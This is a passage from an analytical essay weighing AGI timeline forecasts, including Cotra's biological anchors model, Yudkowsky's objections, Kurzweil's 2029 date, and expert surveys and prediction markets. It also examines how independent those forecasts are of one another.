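Yudkowsky had rejected the whole approach in 2021, before anyone knew that the growth rates were wrong. In his view, the date of AGI depends on how much computing power is available, how much researchers know about building minds, and how much computing power it takes to build AGI at each level of knowledge. He argued that people can graph the first but can't measure the second well and know almost nothing about the third, so they can't calculate when AGI will arrive.

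Yudkowsky thought biology could not be used to predict when AGI would arrive. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict AGI for the year when computers could draw 20 watts, because brains and computers use energy so differently. He argued that they use computation just as differently. Comparing their computation only seems more reasonable because people know less about it.

Yudkowsky also objected to treating better algorithms as a steady reduction in the compute needed for a given result. If that requirement halved every two to three years, it fell about fiftyfold between 2006 and 2021. If that were the whole effect, someone using the methods of 2006 could have matched the AI of 2021 with fifty times the compute. He thought this absurd, because the networks of 2006 stopped improving when researchers made them much deeper.

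The objection is strong against a precise date, but some of Yudkowsky's own expectations did not hold up. He suspected that systems like GPT-3 would stop improving at about the level one might expect of a GPT-4. Alexander answers that the relation between compute and performance has mostly held, and that by early 2026 no new approach had replaced the one Cotra was measuring. He considers the reasoning models of 2024, which use more computation on each answer, too small a change to count as a new approach. Some of Yudkowsky's defenders say these models were exactly the sort of shift Yudkowsky had warned about.

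Alexander does credit Yudkowsky with a good argument for dates before 2050. Either current methods would succeed early, or researchers would have decades to find more efficient ones. But that argument doesn't show how much earlier than 2050 to expect AI. In his essay, a dialogue, Yudkowsky has the foundation object that an estimate can't be both meaningless and predictably too late. Yudkowsky concedes this and separates his claims. He holds that the biological estimate is very weak evidence about timing, and that his own view of AI makes 2050 seem too late.

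In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, accepts most of the criticisms he has heard of the model but values it for limiting the range of plausible dates. This more modest use is easier to defend than a median of 2052. Yudkowsky replied that even an upper limit assumes the imagined training method would work.

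### Whether the answer came first

Yudkowsky also suspected that the answer was influenced by what sounded reasonable. He cites Platt's law, a joke that forecasters always put strong AI thirty years away, and notes that Cotra's date of about 2050 was thirty years from 2020. When his imagined opponents explain their estimate of algorithmic progress, he replies that they have revealed which adjustable number produced the thirty years.

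A reader of Alexander's review made a similar suggestion without accusing Cotra of dishonesty. The reader thought social pressure might have roughly determined which answer was acceptable, so if Cotra had used a faster rate of algorithmic progress, she might have adjusted something else to compensate. The reader pointed out that in 2022, when she moved her median to 2040, she attributed the change mostly to further thought and conversation, and that opinion around her had moved in the same direction.

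Alexander replied that she had almost no other research on algorithmic progress to choose from, and that the result would have been much too late even if she had rounded in the other direction. His figures mostly support this. If effective compute was expected to grow 3.6-fold a year with 30 percent annual algorithmic progress, compute itself was growing 2.8-fold. With the study's unadjusted 68 percent, effective compute would have grown about 4.7-fold a year, and closing the gap of twelve orders of magnitude would have taken 18 years instead of 22. Her caution therefore made the forecast about four years later, which is less than the delay due to the weak evidence.

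But as the reader answered, Cotra had other ways to reach an earlier date. Her 2022 revision changed about five things, and none was simply a faster rate of algorithmic progress. So social pressure remains possible, though nothing shows that it decided the answer. Publishing her assumptions at least let other people find and correct the error.

### What each side would have to say about Kurzweil

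Yudkowsky's defenders replied to Alexander that a forecast has to be right, and that Cotra's 169 pages of careful work deserve no credit if the date is wrong. One of them wanted valid reasoning as well as an accurate result, but the others judged forecasts almost entirely by the result.

That standard is awkward for them if AGI arrives in 2029. Kurzweil would then have beaten Cotra by more than twenty years, using the kind of graph that Yudkowsky rejects. He would also have beaten Yudkowsky, who declined to name a year apart from a half-serious bet at even odds on 2030. In about 2004 Yudkowsky asked Kurzweil why computing should stay on the same curve after machines as clever as people began to design it. Kurzweil answered that their faster research was what would keep it there. Yudkowsky called this "bizarre worship of graphs" because it treats the curve, rather than the researchers, as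 the cause of progress. If Kurzweil's date proves right, Yudkowsky can maintain that criticism only by judging forecasts on their reasoning as well as their accuracy, and he would then have to consider Cotra's reasoning too.

Platt's law fits Kurzweil's forecast as well as it fits Cotra's, since 2029 was exactly thirty years away when he made the forecast in 1999. If the coincidence is a reason to doubt her calculation, it should count equally against his.

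Under Alexander's more generous standard, Cotra earns credit for a good structure despite her date, so Kurzweil must lose some for a poor one, even if his date is right. He set the target too low because he left out training, and he assumed too slow a rate because he left out budgets and algorithms. The first mistake made his date earlier and the second made it later. Cotra corrected the first much more completely than the second, so her date is later than his and, if current forecasts are right, further from the truth.

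Alexander's standard is better for deciding which method to use again. Using measured growth rates moves the forecast from Davidson's version of Cotra's model from 2040 to 2034, closer to what most forecasters who follow AI now expect. Better data improves Cotra's method, but in Kurzweil's it only delays the hardware date and still gives no date for the software.

All of this assumes that Cotra's date is wrong, which nobody knows yet. Researchers have since measured algorithmic progress and found that her estimate was too low, and that holds whenever AGI arrives. But the case against her median date still rests on other people's forecasts. Even if transformative AI arrives in 2029, it will have come in a period to which she gave a little under 10 percent probability, about as much as the random guesser in the earlier example gave to the five years around that date. That would be a poor result,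 but one she had allowed for. Her test, a tenfold speedup in economic growth, is also harder to meet than Kurzweil's. If it isn't met until 2050, her date will have been right despite her low estimate of algorithmic progress, and she will need the same defence as Kurzweil.

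## Testing whether experts reached the date on independent evidence

The case against Cotra's date, like much of the case for Kurzweil's, rests on what other forecasters now believe. Suppose one doctor makes a diagnosis from an old X-ray, and ten others later agree after looking at a modern scan. Their agreement is more than repetition because the scan is evidence the first doctor lacked. But all ten looked at the same scan, so if the scanner is faulty, they are probably all wrong. Similarly, experts who name dates near 2029 may have much better evidence than Kurzweil had in 1999, but share so much of it that their forecasts count as only a few independent opinions.

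### How the dates moved

For most of the time since 1999, AI researchers did not move towards Kurzweil's date. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) found 19 surveys about human-level AI, going back to 1972. Every combined forecast was later than 2030, and most fell between 2035 and 2050. From 2016 the forecasts were later still, mostly between 2040 and 2070.

Harder questions explain some of that movement. For *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked in 2012 and 2013 when machines would do most human professions at least as well as a typical human. The 2016 survey asked when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which reported the 2016 results, points out that the easier definitions in earlier surveys should have produced earlier dates.

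Four large surveys since then have questioned people who published at leading AI conferences.

| Year of survey | Researchers | Even odds by | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 45 |
| 2019 | 296 | 2060 | 41 |
| 2022 | About 740 | 2060 | 38 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 24 |

The 2019 question used a slightly lower threshold, more than 90 percent of economically relevant tasks. Zhang and colleagues also repeated the 2016 question to 49 of its original respondents. Their combined date moved from 2062 to 2076. With so few people, that change could be chance, but their date did not move closer to 2029 despite three years of rapid progress.

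The crowd on Metaculus moved much further. According to 80,000 Hours, the site's median forecast for general AI was about fifty years away in 2020. Hadshar, reporting on a 2022 forecasting tournament, puts it at 2040 that October. In February 2026 the median was 2033, two years later than it had been a year earlier, and by October it was November 2030. The site's easier question, about weakly general AI, had already reached 2028 in October 2022. Kurzweil's claim that Metaculus "exactly agreed with me" that May therefore fits the easier question much better than the one about general AI.

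### The reasons forecasters gave

The 2023 survey took place after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, which probably explains most of the thirteen-year shift in when researchers expected AI to be able to do everything. But *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that their dates for 32 particular tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a bestseller, moved by only one year on average, with 21 moving earlier and 11 later. If the researchers had based their date for everything on their dates for individual tasks, the two should have moved together.

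The wording of the question also affected the answers more than a year of news did. Researchers asked to name the year with even odds gave one 17 years away, while those asked for probabilities for fixed years implied one 34 years away. Both figures were below the previous survey's combined 37 years, so the shift was real, but given the gap between them, many of the researchers can't have had a firm date in mind.

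In 2023, Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly* reviewed the comments in which Metaculus forecasters explained their predictions. The forecast for the easier question started at 2055, fell to 2033 after GPT-3, and then rose by about fifteen years for no reason he could find. It fell steeply again around April 2022, and neither ChatGPT nor GPT-4 changed it much after that. Most commenters attributed the 2022 fall to Google's language model PaLM, which used more computing than GPT-3 and improved about as much as expected from earlier results. A month later DeepMind published Gato, a single network that could play Atari games, caption images and stack blocks with a robot arm. One forecaster wrote that Google could now turn money into smarter AI without waiting for theoretical breakthroughs. Another said that PaLM's results had been predictable but still removed uncertainty.

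These are good reasons, and they concern the software, for which Kurzweil had no dated argument. The researchers surveyed that summer could have read the same papers, yet their date stayed at 2060, so the two groups were evidently not just copying each other.

Daniel Kokotajlo, then at OpenAI, told Alexander's readers that people often change their dates because they have rethought the arguments, but that they tend to do this just after a striking event, when everyone else is discussing dates too. A forecaster's argument may therefore be sound even if both the argument and its timing came from the same conversation that influenced hundreds of others.

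### How earlier surveys scored

Alexander also checked how well the researchers had predicted particular milestones. As of 2023, the 2016 group's dates had been too early for six milestones and too late for six others. Only one result fell outside their 90 percent range. They had expected AI to beat the best human players of the video game Angry Birds by then, and it hadn't. They had predicted that AI would be able to write a good high school history essay in 2023, which was exactly right.

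The 2022 group did far worse, although it answered the same questions with six more years of evidence. Nine milestones arrived earlier than its median dates and none arrived later. The researchers had given eight of the nine less than a 10 percent chance of arriving so early. Some had already happened. For example, an AI had beaten top poker players in 2019, but the researchers predicted this for 2027. ChatGPT reached five more milestones three months after the survey closed, when the researchers had predicted they were four to ten years away.

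Alexander suspects something like Platt's law, with people naming a number of years that sounds reasonable for an easy, medium or hard problem. In the six years between the two surveys, the typical milestone date moved three years later, halfway between staying fixed and staying the same number of years away. If Alexander is right, the 2016 group did well because AI happened to progress at about the speed that sounded reasonable to its members.

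Its good score was also based only on short-term milestones. The same group predicted that AI would first produce proofs worthy of the top mathematics journals in 2066, about forty years too late.

Researchers were also poor at predicting the order in which AI would reach milestones. In 2022 the correlation between the expected and actual order was only 0.1 to 0.2. So neither the shift in their forecasts towards 2029 nor the remaining gap is strong evidence about when AGI will arrive.

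### What Kurzweil could not have known

Kurzweil had a curve for the price of computing but no measurements of how computing turns into ability. Researchers have since found that each doubling of the computing or data used in training reduces a language model's errors in predicting text by a steady fraction, a pattern they call scaling laws. Sarma and colleagues note that these laws have held while computing grew by several orders of magnitude. But nobody knows how few of these errors a generally intelligent machine would make.

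METR comes closer to measuring ability. Sarma and colleagues report that the length of software task an AI could complete with a 50% success rate doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. In December 2025 it was nearly five hours. At that pace, it would reach a working week of 40 hours after three doublings, in September 2027. It would reach a working month of about 170 hours near the end of 2028, and a working year of 2,000 hours near the end of 2030.

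Kurzweil's deadline falls between the last two dates, so whether METR's trend supports him depends on whether AGI has to do a month's work unaided or a year's. METR's curve is much better than his because it tracks what AI does, not just what computers cost, but a forecaster still has to choose the threshold for AGI. The trend also covers only software, at a success rate that few employers would accept.

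Benchmarks, the standard tests of AI systems, are a third kind of evidence Kurzweil lacked. The best score on one that covers 57 academic subjects rose from about 44 percent in 2020 to over 86 percent in 2024, close to the level of human experts. Sarma and colleagues describe how such scores can mislead everyone at once. When researchers removed one of the answer options from questions in that test, GPT-4 could guess the missing option 57 percent of the time, probably because some of the questions were in its training data. Thousands of forecasters who saw the inflated score could all have moved their dates too early for the same reason.

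Researchers also give hardware a smaller role than Kurzweil did. The 2023 survey asked them how AI progress over the past decade would have changed with half as much of each of five inputs: researchers' effort, falling computing costs, training data, funding and better algorithms. They thought that halving the fall in computing costs would have slowed progress the most, but that all five inputs mattered substantially. The survey's write-up treats this as evidence against the common view that cheap computing is the dominant cause of AI progress. An expert who reached 2029 by reasoning this way would have relied on more than Kurzweil's graph.

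### How many separate opinions the experts amount to

Better evidence does not make the forecasters independent of one another. Averaging many forecasts removes the errors that differ from person to person, but it leaves any error they share. Robert Clemen and Robert Winkler showed in 1985 how quickly this limits the value of a crowd. Suppose n forecasters are equally accurate, and the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ. If one forecaster's error has variance σ², the error of their average has variance

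σ² × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n

An average of m fully independent forecasters would have variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent forecasters that the crowd is worth:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

| Correlation of errors | Worth of 10 forecasters | Worth of 2,000 forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 2,000 |
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 95 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2 |

Metaculus has about 1,900 forecasters on its general AI question. With a correlation (ρ) of 0.1 between them, they are worth about ten independent forecasters. Another 2,000 like them would raise that number by only about 0.02, because a crowd of any size is worth at most 1/ρ independent forecasters.

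Agreement among forecasters is much stronger evidence for a date when more of them reached it independently. If each independent forecaster's agreement multiplied the odds of the date by 1.5, ten would multiply them by about 58 and two by only 2.25.

Nobody can measure ρ for AGI dates yet, because nobody will know the errors until AGI arrives. Milestones that have already happened allow a rough guess. In a large crowd the personal errors nearly cancel, so the error of the group's forecast is almost entirely the shared part. If e is the typical size of the group's error and s is how far individuals typically are from the group's figure, then

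ρ = e² / (e² + s²)

Respondents to the 2022 survey estimated that five milestones would take 5, 4, 5, 10 and 9 years, but ChatGPT reached them in three months. The root-mean-square error is 6.8 years. If individual answers also typically differed from the group's figure by 6.8 years, ρ would be 0.5. For ρ to be as low as 0.1, they would have to differ by about 20 years, which is a lot for tasks that the group placed within ten years, though some researchers do give extremely late dates.

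The estimate is probably too high, because these five tasks all came early. Other tasks may still come late, and including them would probably reduce the typical error. A correlation between 0.1 and 0.5 seems a fair guess for people in one field answering one survey. With a correlation in that range, hundreds or thousands of respondents would provide as much evidence as two to ten independent forecasters.

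### Forecasters who had read Kurzweil

Of the well-known forecasts, DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg's most clearly originated in Kurzweil's. In *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, an interview with Patel, he said he formed his view around 2001 after reading *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. The book persuaded him that computing power and the quantity of data would both grow exponentially for decades. He reasoned that this growth would raise the value of algorithms that could use both, so people would look for such algorithms and probably find them. Better algorithms would in turn make computing and data more valuable and attract more investment.

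He then looked for a threshold. He calculated that during the 2020s it should become possible to train a model on far more data than a person experiences in a lifetime, and he expected that to eventually lead to AGI.

In 2011 Legg wrote that his forecast had not changed. It was a log-normal distribution, which has a long tail of late dates, and its peak at 2025 and mean at 2028 put the even-odds date at about 2027. *Another Prediction for Human-Level AI* (Al Fin, 2009) records an earlier version with a 90 percent range from 2018 to 2036. Unlike Kurzweil, Legg published enough for others to score his forecast properly.

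Legg's forecast shares one of Kurzweil's errors. According to Al Fin, Legg expected computers that perform 10¹⁸ operations a second to be commonplace by 2020. The first machine to reach that speed on the standard world ranking did so in 2022. But Legg relied on learning from data instead of scanning the brain, and AI did develop that way. His date is partly independent of Kurzweil's, since it uses the same hardware trend but a much better account of the software.

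Legg's forecast also agrees with Kurzweil's date less closely than people often suppose. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* reports that his even odds apply to a machine that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do. He expects full AGI, which could match exceptional feats such as devising new scientific theories, three to six years later. Kurzweil's standard, an educated human, falls somewhere between the two.

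Other links are weaker. Mustafa Suleyman, who founded DeepMind with Legg and Demis Hassabis, endorsed Kurzweil's 2024 book as essential reading, which shows admiration but not where he got his own expectations. In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) argue that the singularity movement, with Kurzweil as its most influential advocate, has continued to shape how many technical experts think about AGI after its vocabulary went out of fashion. Their evidence is a history of ideas, so it can't show how many experts took a date from him.

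Models that forecast AI from computing power, including Bio Anchors, also share the form of Kurzweil's argument. They extend a trend until it crosses a threshold, and several compare machines with the brain. Arguments of the same form can easily agree. Fisher and Severini describe how the historian Henry Adams derived a law of acceleration from the growth of coal mining. In 1909 he predicted that technological progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. That date is only four years before Kurzweil's, although coal mining has nothing to do with AGI.

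Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks, are the best evidence that experts reached the date independently. Legg told TIME that both had thought his prediction "pretty crazy". In 2023 they changed their minds and predicted human-level AI in five to twenty years, or 2028 to 2043. People who had long rejected a date are unlikely to have adopted it out of loyalty to its author. But they changed their minds in the same year, after seeing the same systems, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if each had done so independently. The middle of their range is also about 2035, later than Kurzweil's 2029.

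### Deference and selection

Hadshar's report on the 2022 tournament contains direct evidence that forecasters relied on one another. The tournament's 169 participants, 80 of them superforecasters and the rest experts, worked in teams for four months and wrote summaries of their arguments. One team cited the forecasts of Cotra, Kurzweil and Metaculus as one of the stronger arguments for an early date, and suggested that it "may be wise to defer somewhat" to people who had studied the question.

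On another question, the same team cited Cotra's revised date, Metaculus, the survey of AI researchers, and a summary by Holden Karnofsky. Karnofsky had based his summary partly on expert opinion and Cotra's model, so anyone who counted these as four sources would have counted some of the evidence twice.

Another team applied Kurzweil's method to 78 years of growth in data processing and argued that even a fraction of that growth would bring vastly more data processing within decades. His idea about the brain, however, led some participants to expect AGI later. One reason they gave was that AI would need a better understanding and mapping of human mental processes.

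Despite this borrowing, the superforecasters' median date for an advanced AI was 2060, 31 years later than Kurzweil's 2029 forecast. The AI had to pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, among other requirements. The experts' median was 2046, and months of discussion had not closed the gap. Participants deferred to others in their arguments, but not enough for everyone to settle on one date.

Ordinary researchers may defer even less, since many don't seem to know what their colleagues think. In the 2023 survey, 44 percent said they disagreed "not much" with the typical AI researcher about when human-level AI would arrive, even though individual answers ranged from a few years to several centuries.

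Selection is a more serious problem, because people who expect AGI soon have more reason to work on it, forecast it and answer surveys about it. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, for example, 72 of the 170 respondents came from a conference on AGI and only 29 from a list of the hundred most cited AI researchers (Walsh 2017, *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*). The AGI group was the most likely to reply and typically gave earlier dates.

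The later conference surveys are less vulnerable to selection bias. Zhang and colleagues got answers from 20 percent of the people they approached and compared them with those who didn't respond. The respondents had somewhat fewer citations and more often worked at universities, but the researchers found no worrying bias. Even an unbiased sample, however, can include groups with different forecasts. In 2023, people who had studied as undergraduates in Asia put human-level AI eleven years earlier than everyone else did, and technical evidence alone can hardly explain that gap.

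Selection affects the groups whose dates are nearest 2029 much more. 80,000 Hours notes that the leaders of AI companies, who in January 2025 expected AGI within two to five years, are bound to be optimists about AI and need to raise money, but have also been among the most accurate about recent progress. Metaculus forecasters and the Samotsvety team also chose to spend time on AI. The Forecasting Research Institute instead recruited its panel for prominence. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) lists highly cited scientists, well-known economists, technical staff at leading AI companies and policy experts. That panel's date is about 2050. Groups closer to building AGI tend to give earlier dates, a pattern that either inside knowledge or self-selection would produce.

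Some specialists also reject the argument from scaling. Sarma and colleagues report that Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner, believes language models can't reach human-level intelligence because they lack a model of the world and the ability to plan. In 2024 he thought human-level AI would take "several years if not a decade", and possibly far longer. The early end of his range overlaps with other experts' forecasts, even though he expects a different method to succeed.

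### Whether the forecast helped to bring the date nearer

Belief in a forecast can also make it come true. Moore's law began as an observation about computer chips. Gordon Moore said that once the industry accepted it, the law became "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because every company knew it would fall behind if it didn't keep to the predicted pace. Sarma and colleagues add that the American chip industry used the law as a baseline for its shared plans.

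The link between Kurzweil's book and AI investment is partly documented. Legg took Kurzweil's forecast seriously enough to begin a doctorate in AI in 2003, and he co-founded DeepMind in 2010 to build AGI. He told Patel that the company may have sped up progress "a bit", but that others would probably have made most of the same advances before long. He also pointed out that DeepMind had no part in ImageNet, the collection of labelled images that drew much of the early investment in the field.

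By early 2026 Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta were spending more than $300 billion a year on AI infrastructure. Some forecasters treat this spending as expert opinion with money behind it. Sarma and colleagues warn that the companies spending the most often make the boldest forecasts, so the spending and the forecasts support each other. A company that doesn't believe in an early date may also spend because it fears a competitor will get there first. Vernor Vinge predicted in 1993 that this fear would make people race to build superhuman machines.

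Crox's figures from the update of Davidson's model put an upper limit on the money's direct effect. Effective compute grew about 12-fold a year, with rising budgets contributing a factor of about 2.5. If budgets had stayed flat, it would have grown 4.8-fold a year. Closing a gap of twelve orders of magnitude from 2020 would then have taken between 17 and 18 years instead of 11, moving the date from 2031 to about 2038.

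Belief in AGI can explain only some of those six or seven years, since much of the money came after ChatGPT had shown that people would use the product. Belief in Kurzweil's date can explain even less. But the calculation leaves out the researchers the money paid for, who also improved the algorithms. His influence seems unlikely to account for more than a few years, and may account for almost none.

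Kurzweil could reply that investment following success is part of his law, because he expected each advance to attract the resources for the next. That fairly describes what happened to computing. But it also means that AI companies' spending can't independently confirm his date, since by his own account the two have a common cause.

### Signs of real confirmation

Sarma and colleagues argue that earlier dates from surveys, prediction sites and computing models strengthen one another because the methods are independent. Elsewhere they say that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, which can lead them to make the same errors. Nobody can check the AGI dates yet, so the best way to tell whether the forecasts are independent is to look at how the forecasters behave and how well they do on other questions.

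If enthusiasm had spread from person to person, events should keep arriving later than the enthusiasts predicted, and on the whole they haven't. In a survey at the start of 2025, respondents' median date for AI better than humans at every cognitive task was 2030. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that they were about right on 2025's benchmarks, too low on the growth of AI companies' revenue, and too high on how much the public would care about AI. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes the survey as tracking something like the outlook of *AI 2027*, so these respondents were the people most likely to overestimate progress. Their record is evidence against simple hype, but one good year on benchmarks can't validate a forecast about general intelligence, particularly if the benchmarks are misleading.

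The 2022 survey points the same way, since the error its researchers shared was to expect milestones too late.

Forecasters who follow evidence should also move their dates in both directions, whereas a fashion for early dates would keep moving them earlier. The record on this is fairly good. The Metaculus forecast moved two years later during 2025 and then back again. Sarma and colleagues report that Kokotajlo moved his date from about 2027 to about 2030 late in 2025, and he has since moved it earlier again. Some movements are only noise, such as the unexplained fifteen-year rise on Metaculus after GPT-3. Kurzweil and Legg have kept their dates throughout, so their present agreement adds almost nothing to the evidence it provided in 2001.

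People with no special interest in AGI provide the hardest test, and so far they do not reach Kurzweil's date of 2029. In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave 2060, and a 1 percent chance that Nick Bostrom, whom the tournament used as a referee, would judge that AGI existed by 2030. In 2026, the superforecasters on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave 2047, assuming AGI arrives this century. The second group's question set a higher bar in most respects, so the real shift towards earlier dates is probably larger than thirteen years. Superforecasters, who are chosen for their forecasting records, have therefore moved a long way towards Kurzweil's date, but theirs is still eighteen years later.
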